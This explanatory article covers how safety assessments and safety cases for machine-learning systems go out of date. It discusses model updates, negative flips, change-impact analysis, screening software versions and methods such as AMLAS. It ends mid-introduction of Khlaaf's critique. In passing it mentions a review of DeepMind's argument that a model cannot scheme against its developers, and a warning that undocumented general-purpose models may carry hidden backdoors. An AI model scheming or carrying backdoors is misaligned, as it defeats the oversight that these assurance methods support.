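# Keeping safety assessments of machine-learning systems current as models change and new hazards appear

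## What a safety assessment covers and how it goes out of date

In a safety assessment, assessors identify the ways a system could hurt people, judge how likely and how serious each one is, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Factories, railways, hospitals and nuclear operators have done this for decades, mostly for equipment that changes little after delivery. The practice suits machine-learning systems less well, because their behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and their makers update them often. An assessment of such a system holds for one version, in one setting, against the hazards known at the time. It can go out of date when any of these changes.

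The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, tells employers in *Steps needed to manage risk* to look for what may cause harm, decide how likely and how serious the harm is, control the risk, write down the significant findings, and review the controls. HSE requires a risk assessment wherever AI affects health and safety at work, and it plans new guidance in 2026/27 on how the law applies. Most of the difficulty with machine-learning systems is in reviewing the controls.

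### From a hazard to a safety case

*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025), a conceptual study from HSE's Science Division and not HSE policy, describes a small self-driving flatbed in a factory. The vehicle carries raw materials to machines inside a manufacturing cell and moves the finished parts on. A learned model sets its steering and speed using cameras and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, rather than following wires or magnetic tracks. People also walk about in the cell.

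*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", a definition from the international guide ISO/IEC Guide 51. In a working system, a hazard is a condition or behaviour that can lead to harm, such as the vehicle failing to detect a person in its path. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The harm here can be fatal. Moving vehicles of all kinds struck and killed 24 of the 126 workers who died in work-related incidents in Great Britain in the year to March 2026, according to the HSE figures in Forbes Solicitors' *HSE publishes latest work-related fatal injury and mesothelioma death statistics* (2026).

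The probability takes more work. Chambers supposes that about once in ten years a person will step into the vehicle's path in a way that would end in a collision if nothing intervened. Four safety measures stand in between. Software that watches for anomalies in the vehicle's own behaviour fails one time in ten. Laser scanners that force a stop fail one time in a hundred, and so does a separate LiDAR system for avoiding collisions. Fencing fails one time in ten. Multiplying these together gives the expected number of collisions a year:

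0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0000001

That is one collision in ten million years, against a target of one in a million. The figures are illustrative, and multiplying them is valid only if the measures fail independently. Chambers warns that nobody can assume this with AI, because if the anomaly software and the main model learned from similar data, both may fail on the same unusual scene. If they always failed together, the anomaly software would not reduce the risk at all, and the estimate would rise to exactly one in a million, leaving no margin.

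An estimate like this assumes that the learned model performs well enough, and somebody has to show that it does. In the fullest worked example, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) start from the hazard of a car missing a stop sign. They ask how many misses per thousand miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver, and how many signs the car will meet in that distance. They also consider how many video frames each sign appears in and how far the car travels before it can stop. From these they derive a requirement that an engineer can test, which is correct detection in 95% of frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres. They turn this into a minimum score on test images, which the model must reach across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction. For the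 factory vehicle, the same reasoning would use its speed and braking distance to set the range at which it must detect a person. The test images would then show people in that cell crouching, carrying boxes or half hidden behind pallets.

The ranges of weather and light are part of what engineers call the operating domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work and for which they assessed it. The test results don't show how the system performs outside that domain.

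A safety case brings all this together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry, and stresses that engineers should maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system goes out of service. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. For the vehicle, the scope would name this version of the model and this cell, with its floor and its lighting. The objective is the one-in-a-million target, the argument is the chain of four independent measures, and the evidence includes the detection tests and the inspection of the fence.

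*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, an argument is valid if evidence supports every claim and the evidence is itself valid. A safety case can therefore become invalid without being edited, if its evidence stops being valid. Some writers build in an expiry point for this reason. In an example for a large general-purpose model, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts around the model, and for a limited amount of further training. Once those allowances run out, the developer must prepare a new case.

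### What a learned component changes

In a conventional program, an engineer can point to the lines that carry out a requirement and, after an edit, trace which other lines depend on them. This isn't possible with a learned component, where representative data sets take the place of detailed specifications, as Paterson and colleagues put it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit many pictures of people, and no line in the vehicle's software defines a person. Gaps in the pictures carry over to the model, so if few of them show dark clothing, the vehicle may be worse at detecting people who wear it.

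Many established safety assessment methods don't work well for machine-learning systems. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, point out that traditional methods rely on design documents or code, which reveal little about how a learned component will behave. They add that its failures often occur when the data it encounters in operation differ from its training data.

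Small repairs are also harder to contain. If the maker adds a few hundred pictures of workers in dark overalls and retrains the model, the vehicle may also respond differently to a crouching person or a wet floor, because all the pictures, old and new, shape the same internal numbers. The maker cannot tell whether this has happened by looking through the new pictures. Training also involves random steps, so results can vary even when the data stay the same. Paterson and colleagues note that each of the many candidate models training produces is distinct, including those that satisfy the same safety requirements. Two versions with equal scores can therefore respond differently to a scene missing from the test images.

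### Four ways an assessment goes out of date

An assessment can lose its hold on the facts in four ways, and the factory vehicle could suffer any of them:

- The system changes: the maker retrains the camera model on new pictures.
- Its surroundings change: the factory lays a glossy floor, and the model misreads the reflections as open space.
- Its use changes: a manager sends the vehicle out of its cell to a loading bay where delivery drivers walk.
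- Knowledge about hazards changes while the system stays the same: a laboratory reports that similar cameras can miss people in reflective clothing, which the workers have worn all along.

A system can change without being retrained. Paterson and colleagues consider a model built with one software library that has to run on a small device with a lighter one. The conversion stores the model's numbers at lower precision, which may weaken its performance, so they rerun the verification on the device itself.

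Slow change in the surroundings is usually called drift. It is a change over time in the inputs a model receives, or in how those inputs relate to the right answer. The glossy floor changes the inputs. If the factory turns a storage area marked with yellow lines into a walkway, the pictures still look the same, but the right response to them changes. Drift is rarely obvious, and Chambers describes the risk from such systems as subtle and often undetected until a potentially critical incident.

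A change of use can raise the risk even when the vehicle works perfectly. Suppose the loading bay has no fence, and people there step into the vehicle's path ten times a year instead of once in ten years. If the other measures are as reliable as before, the collision rate becomes 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 per year, or one collision in ten thousand years, which is a hundred times the target rate.

Changes in knowledge are the easiest to overlook because nothing happens at the factory to draw attention to them. For example, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) describes 167 trials in which three small SUVs were driven at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing the road at night. The trials varied the mannequin's clothing and the street lighting. In some, it wore black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, a pattern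 that helps human drivers recognise a walking person. The Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow for the mannequin with the strips under any lighting, though both slowed in some conditions when it wore plain black. The Subaru Forester hit the mannequin only once in all its trials. The Honda had earlier earned an "advanced" rating in the night test run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the American body behind the study. The dummies in that test wear black shirts and blue trousers, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

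Kidd and Spivey tested only three cars, with the strips on black cloth rather than the fluorescent material of standard workwear, and they do not know why the two systems failed. Later tests by the motoring organisation AAA used the high-visibility clothing of roadside assistance crews. At night, the effects ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, as the AASHTO Journal reported in *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*. These results do not prove that a given factory vehicle has the fault, but they are a good reason to test it with a mannequin in a reflective vest. British law already covers such a case. Under *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999*, an employer must review an assessment after a significant change in what it covers, and also where "there is reason to suspect that it is no longer valid".

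### Findings, hazard list and method

Asking whether an assessment "still stands" combines three questions that can have different answers: whether its findings about the system need revision, whether its list of hazards does, and whether its method does.

The news about reflective clothing affects the findings, hazard list and method of the factory's assessment differently. The finding that the vehicle detects people reliably is now in doubt for anyone in a reflective vest, and new tests will settle it. The hazard list may need very little change, because it already includes failing to detect a person, and the clothing is only a further cause. The method has a more serious problem, because a test that always dresses its mannequin in plain clothes will pass a vehicle with the same fault next year. Kidd and Spivey suggest that testing organisations add other clothing, and suspect that the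 present mannequin requirements encourage makers to design for the mannequin.

A safety assessment can also fail because its list of hazards is incomplete. Paterson and colleagues report on a system that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer, now in clinical trials and clinical use. Problems in deployment revealed hazardous conditions that nobody had identified at the design stage, so its assessors reopened the original hazard analysis. In one such condition, the system correctly classifies a sample as positive but marks too little on its map of the tissue. More tests of classification accuracy would not have revealed this error.

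Whether safety measures fail independently affects how an assessment can combine their failure rates. If a vehicle's anomaly software and its main model tend to fail together, multiplying the two rates gives the wrong probability that both will fail, however carefully each rate was measured.

The distinction matters because an outdated finding concerns only one system, while a faulty method casts doubt on every assessment that relied on it, including assessments of systems that haven't changed since. A company can also answer one question and neglect another. If it reruns its old tests on each new version, its findings will be current, but it will still have no results for any hazard those tests don't cover.

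### The main answers on offer

One way to keep an assessment current is to reassess the system after every change. The IET calls for an impact analysis of each modification or upgrade, and suggests automated tests that check the changed model against the original pass criteria. Paterson and colleagues apply their deployment checks to every later update. The factory would rerun its tests before using any new version of the camera model on the floor.

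Another approach is to reassess when a trigger occurs, meaning an event or measurement, set in advance, that requires a review. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. It lists model updates, jumps in capability, wider deployment and new intelligence about threats as suitable triggers. It also warns that without such a mechanism even a well-made safety case "degrades silently". For the vehicle, a trigger could be a near miss or a fall in the detection rate below a set level.

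Chambers recommends moving from one-time assessment to triggered reviews and management throughout the system's life, but also finds that periodic or trigger-based reviews can miss some risks that vary with time. Continuous reassessment is meant to catch those risks. *CUBICS* (2026) describes its aim as keeping the safety argument valid throughout a system's life by monitoring the system's behaviour, detecting weaknesses in the argument and updating the safety case as the system or its environment changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes frameworks in which monitors check for departures from the design assumptions, and each claim gains or loses support as evidence arrives. Under such a framework, a week of poor detections would weaken the vehicle's safety case within that week.

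The remaining answer is to design the system so that little needs reassessing. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), an update to one component may require only local checks if it preserves the component's "interface contract", the agreed terms that the other parts rely on. The IET expects many systems to need a layer of fixed rules around the learned part to keep its behaviour within safe limits. The factory vehicle's laser scanners are close to this. They work by conventional, predictable means and force a stop regardless of the camera model's output, so a maker who retrains that model can leave the scanners' one-in-a-hundred failure rate unchanged in the assessment.

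## Working out which evidence a model update invalidates

Suppose the maker of the factory vehicle retrains its camera model on a few thousand new pictures. The type of model, the cell, the fence and the laser scanners stay the same. Somebody now has to decide which parts of the old safety case still hold by working out which claims and evidence the change affects. Engineers call this change-impact analysis.

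*Safety Case Maintenance*, by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, reviews research from 2000 to 2020 on keeping safety cases up to date. The road-vehicle standards ISO 26262 and UL 4600 require engineers to analyse the impact of a change and then update the safety case, but the review found no standard that gives concrete techniques for doing so. A change affects some parts of a safety case directly and others indirectly. For example, replacing a model directly affects the detection test run on the old one, and indirectly affects the collision estimate that uses the test's result. An analysis that misses affected parts leaves false claims in the safety case, while flagging too many parts makes engineers repeat tests unnecessarily.

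### Why a better average does not settle the matter

Comparing overall scores is not enough, because a model with a higher score can still fail where the old one succeeded. Suppose the old model is right on 95% of 10,000 test pictures and the new one on 96%. If the new model is wrong on 2% of the 9,500 pictures the old model got right, it has introduced 190 errors. To reach 9,600 correct, it must also have fixed 290 of the old model's 500 errors. Nearly half of the new model's 400 errors are therefore new.

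How much the new errors matter depends on which pictures they affect. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 pictures show a person within the vehicle's braking distance, and the old model missed three of them. If 60 of the 190 new errors fall in this group, the new model misses 63 of the 300, or 21% instead of 1%. The corrected pictures might all show people at the far end of the cell, but the overall score weights both kinds of picture equally.

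Researchers call these new errors negative flips. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as the probability that the new model is wrong given that the old one was right, which is the 2% in the example. They measured flips in five updates of small open language models, each of which raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. The old versions solved between 43 and 125 of 164 programming exercises, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the exercises its predecessor had solved, or at least 8% of them.

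These models had seven to nine billion parameters and were answering exercises, so the rate can't be used to estimate one for a pedestrian detector. How hard the flips were to predict matters more for impact analysis, because engineers who could predict them could retest only the affected cases. Sheng and Lu measured how well the old model's uncertainty predicted flips, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.74 to 0.84 on one set of multiple-choice questions but only 0.44 to 0.64 on the programming exercises. Other signals, such as how far the update had shifted the model's probabilities, helped only on some tasks and updates. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that in image classification even confident, correct predictions can flip, and that flips are most likely when an update adds new categories. A maker who retests only the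 cases where the old model was unsure will therefore miss some regressions.

In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) ran two versions of a tuberculosis screening program on stored X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City. Of these people, 280 had tested positive in the laboratory. The program gives each X-ray an abnormality score, and the clinic sends everyone above a threshold for a laboratory test. The new version was better at ranking sick people above healthy ones, raising the area under the curve, the usual measure of this, from 0.76 to 0.78. It also gave nearly everyone higher scores.

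| Version and threshold | Sent for a laboratory test | With tuberculosis (of 280) | Without it (of 2,428) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 0.217 | 1,568 | 253 | 1,315 |
| New version, 0.217 | 2,138 | 270 | 1,868 |
| New version, 0.480 | 1,633 | 253 | 1,380 |

A clinic that installed the update and kept its threshold would have found 17 more people with tuberculosis and sent 553 more people without it for testing. The share of people without tuberculosis whom the program correctly cleared fell from 45.8% to 23.1%. With a new threshold of 0.480, the two versions performed about equally, so most of the update's benefit disappeared. The stored X-rays under-represent people with normal chests, so the figures in a real programme would differ. But the update clearly invalidated the evidence for the old threshold, even though the developer had not changed the threshold itself.

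### Recording what each item of evidence depends on

In *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, Jaradat and Graydon (2014) proposed labelling each item of evidence with its version number, the stage of development it came from, the clause of the safety standard that requires it, and an "input manifest" that lists everything the engineers used to produce it, with versions. Software can then search the manifests and flag a test as out of date if, for example, it used version 3 of some input and version 4 now exists.

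Their example is a system that estimates the fuel level in a heavy road vehicle, where the driver can lose power steering and brakes by running out of fuel. Engineers had used a checking tool to prove that the program's five threads could never get stuck. Suppose a colleague later removes one thread and moves its tasks into another, creating version 1.1 of the design. The colleague updates the part of the argument about what the threads do but forgets the proof. The software finds that the proof's manifest lists an older design and flags both the proof and the claim it supports. With fuller records, it could also follow indirect inputs, for instance from a durability test to a table of component failures, and then to the fault analysis that uses the table.

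In the factory, the manifest of every detection test would name version 3 of the camera model, and the manifest of the fence inspection would not. Installing version 4 would therefore flag all the detection tests but not the fence inspection. This is correct but coarse, because a version number shows only that the model has changed, not how it has changed.

In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) attach tags to the parts of the safety argument and turn each item of evidence into a measured quantity or a logical formula. After a change, an engineer queries the argument to highlight the evidence that has become invalid.

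They illustrate this with a camera-based emergency braking system. If the system brakes for something that isn't there, a vehicle close behind may run into the car. Some made-up numbers show how the query would work. Suppose the car brakes only when a detection lasts a tenth of a second. The model processes 30 frames a second, so a false detection must persist for three consecutive frames to trigger braking. If false detections occur independently in one frame per thousand, the chance of this happening in any given three frames is 0.001³, or one in a billion. The maker then installs a larger retrained model that makes half as many false detections but processes only ten frames a second. A tenth of a second now covers a single frame, so the chance of needless braking rises to 0.0005, or one in two thousand.

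An engineer who looked only at the false-detection rate would see an improvement. With Cheng and colleagues' approach, the claim about the vehicle behind would be tagged with frame rate, and its evidence would be a formula that includes it. The query would find the claim, and recalculating the formula would show that the evidence no longer supports the claim. This works only if someone thought to include the frame rate in the formula.

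### Confining the change to a few numbers

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) try to establish in advance which numbers a new model can change. In their safety case for the perception part of an automated car, they calculate a limit on the crash rate from lower-level limits. For each hazardous situation, they multiply how often it arises, how likely the model is to make a dangerous run of errors in it, and how likely those errors are to end in a crash.

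They work through the case of a car driving towards a stopped car at 40 km/h, with a learned detector that processes ten LiDAR frames a second. From physics and simulation they found that, at the worst moment, interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds is enough to cause a collision. That is five frames. The car's tracking software remembers an object and drops it only after nine missed frames in a row, so the detector must miss the stopped car at least 14 times during an approach of at most 55 frames. If p is the chance of a miss in one frame, and misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more is

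Σ (from k = 14 to 55) C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55.

In tests, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames, which Salay and colleagues raise to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. They had only 67 frames of crowded scenes, so the same allowance raises that rate more, from 4.5% to 11.0%. The formula then gives 0.0000115 for ordinary scenes and 0.00206 for crowded ones, or about 0.0001 when weighted by how common each kind of scene is. They also assume that every such run of errors ends in a crash, and that the car meets this situation at every intersection, or in 0.22% of frames. The final limit is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame.

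When the maker retrains the detector, only the miss rates per frame need measuring again. The test sets stay as they are, and software can recalculate everything above them. Suppose an update cuts the ordinary miss rate to 5% and raises the crowded one to 13%:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes | Average miss rate | Chance of a dangerous run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 6.7% | 11.0% | 6.9% | 0.0001 |
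| Supposed update | 5.0% | 13.0% | 5.3% | 0.0004 |

The average score improves by more than a fifth, but the crash limit roughly quadruples because long runs of misses happen mostly in crowds. An assessor who compared only average scores would have approved this update, whereas the recalculation reveals the problem.

The structure of the argument depends partly on the particular model, although Salay and colleagues hold that it depends only on the perception task. They admit that misses are not independent for unusual cars, because a detector that misses one once will probably keep missing it. In the extreme case, a 6.7% miss rate means a 6.7% chance of failure during the approach instead of one in 87,000. Which cars count as unusual depends on the training images, so it can change when the maker retrains the model. They also consider only missed detections in their worked example and assume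 that the system places a detected car correctly. If an update made the detector find more cars but misjudge their distance, every recalculated number would improve, but the vehicle could still become more dangerous. They point out that the frequency of the situation can also depend on the model, if the driving policy avoids busy roads because the detector does badly there.

### Matching the work to the size of the change

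Under current practice a retrained model needs the whole assessment again, however small the change. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, want the work to be proportionate. They take the name from transfer learning, in which engineers keep most layers of a trained network fixed and retrain only the rest. Their process, developed at the University of York, has three stages:

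1. The maker builds a safety case with AMLAS, York's method for learned components, which runs from scope and requirements through data and training to testing and deployment. The maker then picks out the assumptions whose failure would undermine the case and sets up monitors for them. For a speech recogniser trained on adult voices, a monitor would look for voices that aren't adult.
2. When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants a better model, engineers judge the effect on the safety case and record their reasoning. They may decide to restrict the system's use and leave the model alone. If they do retrain, they plan the training and the assessment together, so as to limit what they must redo.
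3. They retrain the model and repeat only the affected parts of AMLAS. If a new kind of object has turned up, for example, they must justify the new pictures and labels, but may not need to re-examine the old data or the fixed layers.

The saving on data is believable, since labels on old pictures stay correct when new pictures arrive. The saving on the model is less certain, because a fixed layer's output passes through retrained layers, which can change the system's answer to an old picture. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that engineers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the data will affect a model. They leave the assessment of impact to human judgement and do not yet have a strategy for partly assessing a model that learns in increments.

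Hospitals already use cruder rules. For one AI product that reads mammograms in routine practice, *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* reports that changes to the model's architecture led to a full test of diagnostic accuracy, while corrections of coding errors led to none. This rule is easy to apply, but it sorts updates by what the developer altered rather than by whether the outputs changed. Correcting an error in how the software scales images could change many outputs. Retraining the same architecture on new data fits neither category well. Running the old and new versions on the same stored images would show, with little effort, whether a fix that was expected to leave the outputs unchanged had altered them.

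Later work has mostly added automation. *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Carlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) deals with arguments that a model's data are sufficient. When the range of inputs changes, the tool it describes identifies the affected data sets and performance requirements and recommends what to do. The paper demonstrates the tool on a pedestrian detector.

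*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) describes software that stores each safety claim as a machine-readable record, with a digital fingerprint of the exact model or data set it concerns. The records form a graph, and after a change the software rechecks only the records that depend on what changed. It calculates some values without new tests. In Zhao's example, 2,000 documents with 80% accuracy are added to a chatbot's knowledge base of 8,000 documents with 95% accuracy, and the software records the weighted average, 92%. That average is correct, but if all the new documents were about drug doses, the chatbot's answers on doses would rely on sources that are only 80% accurate.

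*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a "continuous-evolution pattern", a reusable outline for a safety argument about systems that change all the time. Its top claim is that "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U". The maker supports this with a controlled procedure for updating and rolling back, a comparison with the previous version on safety benchmarks, safety indicators from operation that stay within limits set beforehand, and a record of who approved the revised case. The older methods help engineers find which evidence is still valid after an update, and the pattern also requires fresh evidence each time. Its weak point is the comparison, which has to show "no statistically significant degradation". A small test set will seldom reveal a significant difference even where one exists, and a benchmark total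 can hide flips as easily as an accuracy score can. Makers would do better to compare the versions hazard by hazard.

### Dependencies that nobody listed

All these methods are only as good as the list of what each claim depends on. Such a list is feasible for conventional software. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues assume that existing procedures are adequate for changes to conventional components. For learned components, they think engineers will almost certainly need to do extra work to show that a change has introduced no unintended behaviour.

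Every training picture affects the whole model, so after any retraining an accurate manifest flags every performance result and saves the engineers no testing of the model.

Other dependencies lie outside the model, where people could list them but often don't. The tuberculosis threshold is one. Codlin and colleagues complain that developers give screening programmes little guidance on what has changed between versions, and that the programmes have had to discover changes in accuracy for themselves. Another is upstream software. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* describes what happened to three breast-cancer models when the imaging software that supplied their input was updated. Two did better on the new images and the third did worse, although the models themselves had not changed. A manifest that listed the imaging software would have flagged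 all three, but finding the one that got worse would still have required testing.

A safety claim can also depend on two components together. The factory assumes that the camera model and the anomaly software fail independently, but retraining both on the same new pictures could undermine that assumption even if each then scores better on its own. Someone checking the manifests would discover this only if they recorded that the independence claim depends on both sets of training data. Lee and colleagues point out that a provider may change its language model without notice, in which case a company that has built its product on that model has no new version number to search for.

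A dependency list is most useful for showing which evidence an update leaves valid. After retraining the camera model, the factory can keep its fence inspection, the failure rate of its laser scanners and its estimate of how often people step into the vehicle's path. It can reuse its test pictures and pass marks, provided they still suit the cell. It should measure the model's performance again, separately for each hazard and condition, and check picture by picture for errors that the old version did not make. Switching to a different type of model would put more of the old evidence in doubt.

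### Use outside demonstrations

Hardly anyone has tried these methods on a working product. Jaradat and Graydon had not implemented theirs when they published it. Salay and colleagues worked through one hazard with a public data set and left a feasibility study for later, and Zhao presents a single chatbot as a proof of concept. Lee and colleagues include a real case, a government system for scoring tenders, but they apply a different pattern to it and give no worked case for the continuous-evolution pattern.

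Cârlan and colleagues found 26 approaches to maintaining safety cases, of which only two were available as commercial tools. They judged that 17 of the 26 can flag parts of a safety case that the change has not affected, and that only two estimate the size of an impact in numbers. They also report that engineers in industry still do this work by hand. For *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice*, de la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2016) surveyed practitioners and received 97 valid responses from 16 fields, according to the technical report, *Survey on safety evidence change impact analysis in practice*. No respondent reported a commercial tool that covered every type of evidence. The survey is ten years old and not specific to machine learning, where the task is harder.

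Medicine has a simpler routine that doesn't require a map of dependencies. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a paper on tuberculosis screening, recommends treating a software update as a change to a clinical intervention. The clinic locks the version in use, runs the new one in the background without acting on its results, resets the threshold, and keeps a plan for returning to the old version. However, Codlin and colleagues think screening programmes are unlikely to run two versions in parallel, so the programmes would have to compare results from before and after the switch or test both versions on stored X-rays.

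## When the type of model changes

A retrained camera model does the same job as the one it replaces, so much of the old assessment still applies to it. A maker may also install a different kind of model. Suppose the factory vehicle's supplier offers three kinds. A reinforcement learner has learned to drive by trial and error in a simulator, using a reward function that added points for arriving and subtracted points for collisions. A general-purpose model accepts pictures and text and can propose the vehicle's next move, although nobody trained it for factories. An agent is a general-purpose model with access to tools. When a worker asks for more steel, the agent checks the stock system, books the lift and sends the vehicle.

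None of these affects the laser scanners. The fence's failure rate holds only while the vehicle stays inside the fence, and an agent that can book a lift may take the vehicle outside it. The evidence about the model itself is weakened more.

### What carries over, part by part

With the camera model, engineers could turn a hazard into a specification, such as the share of frames in which the model must detect a person within braking distance. Nothing similar works for a reinforcement learner, because a single action is rarely right or wrong on its own. Turning left may be safe or dangerous depending on what the vehicle does next. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore evaluates whole journeys. In its example, a simulated delivery vehicle must cross an area with eight unsafe zones and an obstacle before its energy runs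 out. The vehicle must arrive on at least 60% of missions, be in unsafe zones for no more than 20 time steps, and have a collision probability of no more than 0.1 per mission. These vehicle requirements apply unchanged to the controller because it does all the driving.

The maker then has to express the requirements as rewards. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, calls for proof that a system which earns the most reward also meets every requirement. A general-purpose model has even less of a specification. As Lee and colleagues stress, its developers train it on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do. The factory still requires that the vehicle not hit people, but it no longer has the chain of smaller requirements that connected this one to the model.

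The operating domain keeps its basic structure but needs new entries. For the camera model, it covered light, weather and flooring. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, rejects labels such as "indoor operation" as too broad. A usable description would also cover tools, payloads, types of object, how close people come, the tasks and who supervises them. For the agent, the factory would add the computer systems it may use and what it may do in each. This domain is harder to enforce because a worker's request can take the agent outside it even if the light and flooring stay the same.

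Evidence about training data changes more. Assessors of a classifier examine a fixed set of labelled pictures, but a reinforcement learner has no such set because the simulator produces each new situation in response to the learner's last action. Imrie and colleagues therefore apply the usual tests of data quality to the simulator. They require it to reproduce real physics, cover the whole operating environment and supply inputs like those from the vehicle's own sensors. The training must also return to rare situations often enough. Adelard is doubtful about models trained only in simulation, since every simulator simplifies and nobody can predict how small differences in the data will affect the result.

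With a general-purpose model, the factory usually can't examine the training data. Adelard warns that many such models come without a record of their code or training data, so they could contain backdoors, meaning faulty behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. It finds general-purpose models easiest to justify in lower-hazard uses, where the risk is too small to warrant building a bespoke model. That justification doesn't apply to a vehicle that steers among people.

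Test coverage was already a weak point. People who test conventional software concentrate on boundary values, such as the exact distance at which the brakes should engage, and trust the program to behave predictably in between. Adelard notes that learned models of all kinds can go wrong far from any boundary. The camera model's maker could at least run thousands of labelled pictures automatically and reuse the labels after each update. If a general-purpose model answers in free text, somebody has to read the answers for each version. At two minutes each, 10,000 answers take 333 hours. The maker could use another model to mark the answers, but would then have to assess that model too.

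Often there is no correct answer to mark against. Lee and colleagues describe how assessors then fall back on arguing that the new system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, which in many cases were never formally certified.

The number of test missions a reinforcement learner needs depends on the collision rate it must stay below. If the true rate were 0.1 per mission, the chance of 29 missions in a row without a collision would be less than 5%, so 29 clean missions are decent evidence that the rate is lower. Equally strong evidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean missions. Only a simulator can run that many, and the result can then be no more accurate than the simulator.

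Test results are easier to repeat for a classifier with fixed weights than for a general-purpose model. Adelard remarks that AI components, like any other software, give the same output for the same input. This is true of the camera model, but general-purpose models usually choose each word partly at random, and Lee and colleagues add that the behaviour of these models varies with the wording of the request. A single pass is therefore weak evidence, and the assessor needs a success rate over many runs. Agents make this harder because each action changes the situation the agent faces next. A system that keeps learning in use is harder still. Adelard thinks the system's owner would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, and considers this infeasible in most cases.

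A company that rents access to a general-purpose model over the internet may lose all control over the supplier and be unable to keep the version it assessed. Lee and colleagues observe that this undermines the assumption that anyone can freeze a configuration after certifying it. Adelard wants configuration control over the training data, the training process and the final model, but the factory would control none of these. It could ask for a contract that fixes the version and requires the supplier to give notice before changing the underlying model.

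### Guidance tied to one type of model

The published methods for assessing learned components have the same limits. AMLAS, the York method, covers models trained on labelled examples before deployment. Paterson and colleagues exclude large language models in a footnote, and list reinforcement learning and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, among the types that need further work.

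Paterson and colleagues report a use of AMLAS outside this scope, on the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learner that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Setting the scope and the safety requirements was a significant challenge. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the model's advice could contribute to them. The later stages had nothing firm to refer to until this was done.

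Imrie and colleagues, also at York, have since produced an adapted version, AMLAS-RL. Its opening stage still sets the scope and allocates safety requirements to the component, which makes sense because those requirements have to be independent of the technology. The largest change is in the data stage, which produces three plans instead of data sets: one for training, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification by a separate team. AMLAS-RL has so far been demonstrated only on the simulated vehicle, whose collision limit is far from a factory's one in a million a year. It does not deal with general-purpose models.

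Aviation guidance has widened in a similar way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its first guidance on machine learning in 2021, for supervised learning in systems that assist people. A second issue in March 2024 added unsupervised learning and systems that work with people as part of a team, and left reinforcement learning for later. EASA's draft specifications, released for consultation in November 2025, covered only supervised and unsupervised learning. An aircraft maker with a reinforcement learner or a language model could borrow ideas from these documents but could not claim to comply with them.

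AMLAS can specify exactly what engineers should check because its scope is narrow and it assumes labelled data and a fixed model. But if a maker switches to another type of model and keeps filling in the same forms, the paperwork will look complete even though some of the evidence is no longer meaningful.

### Khlaaf's case against borrowed methods

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that AI developers have borrowed methods from older fields without the conditions that make those methods work.

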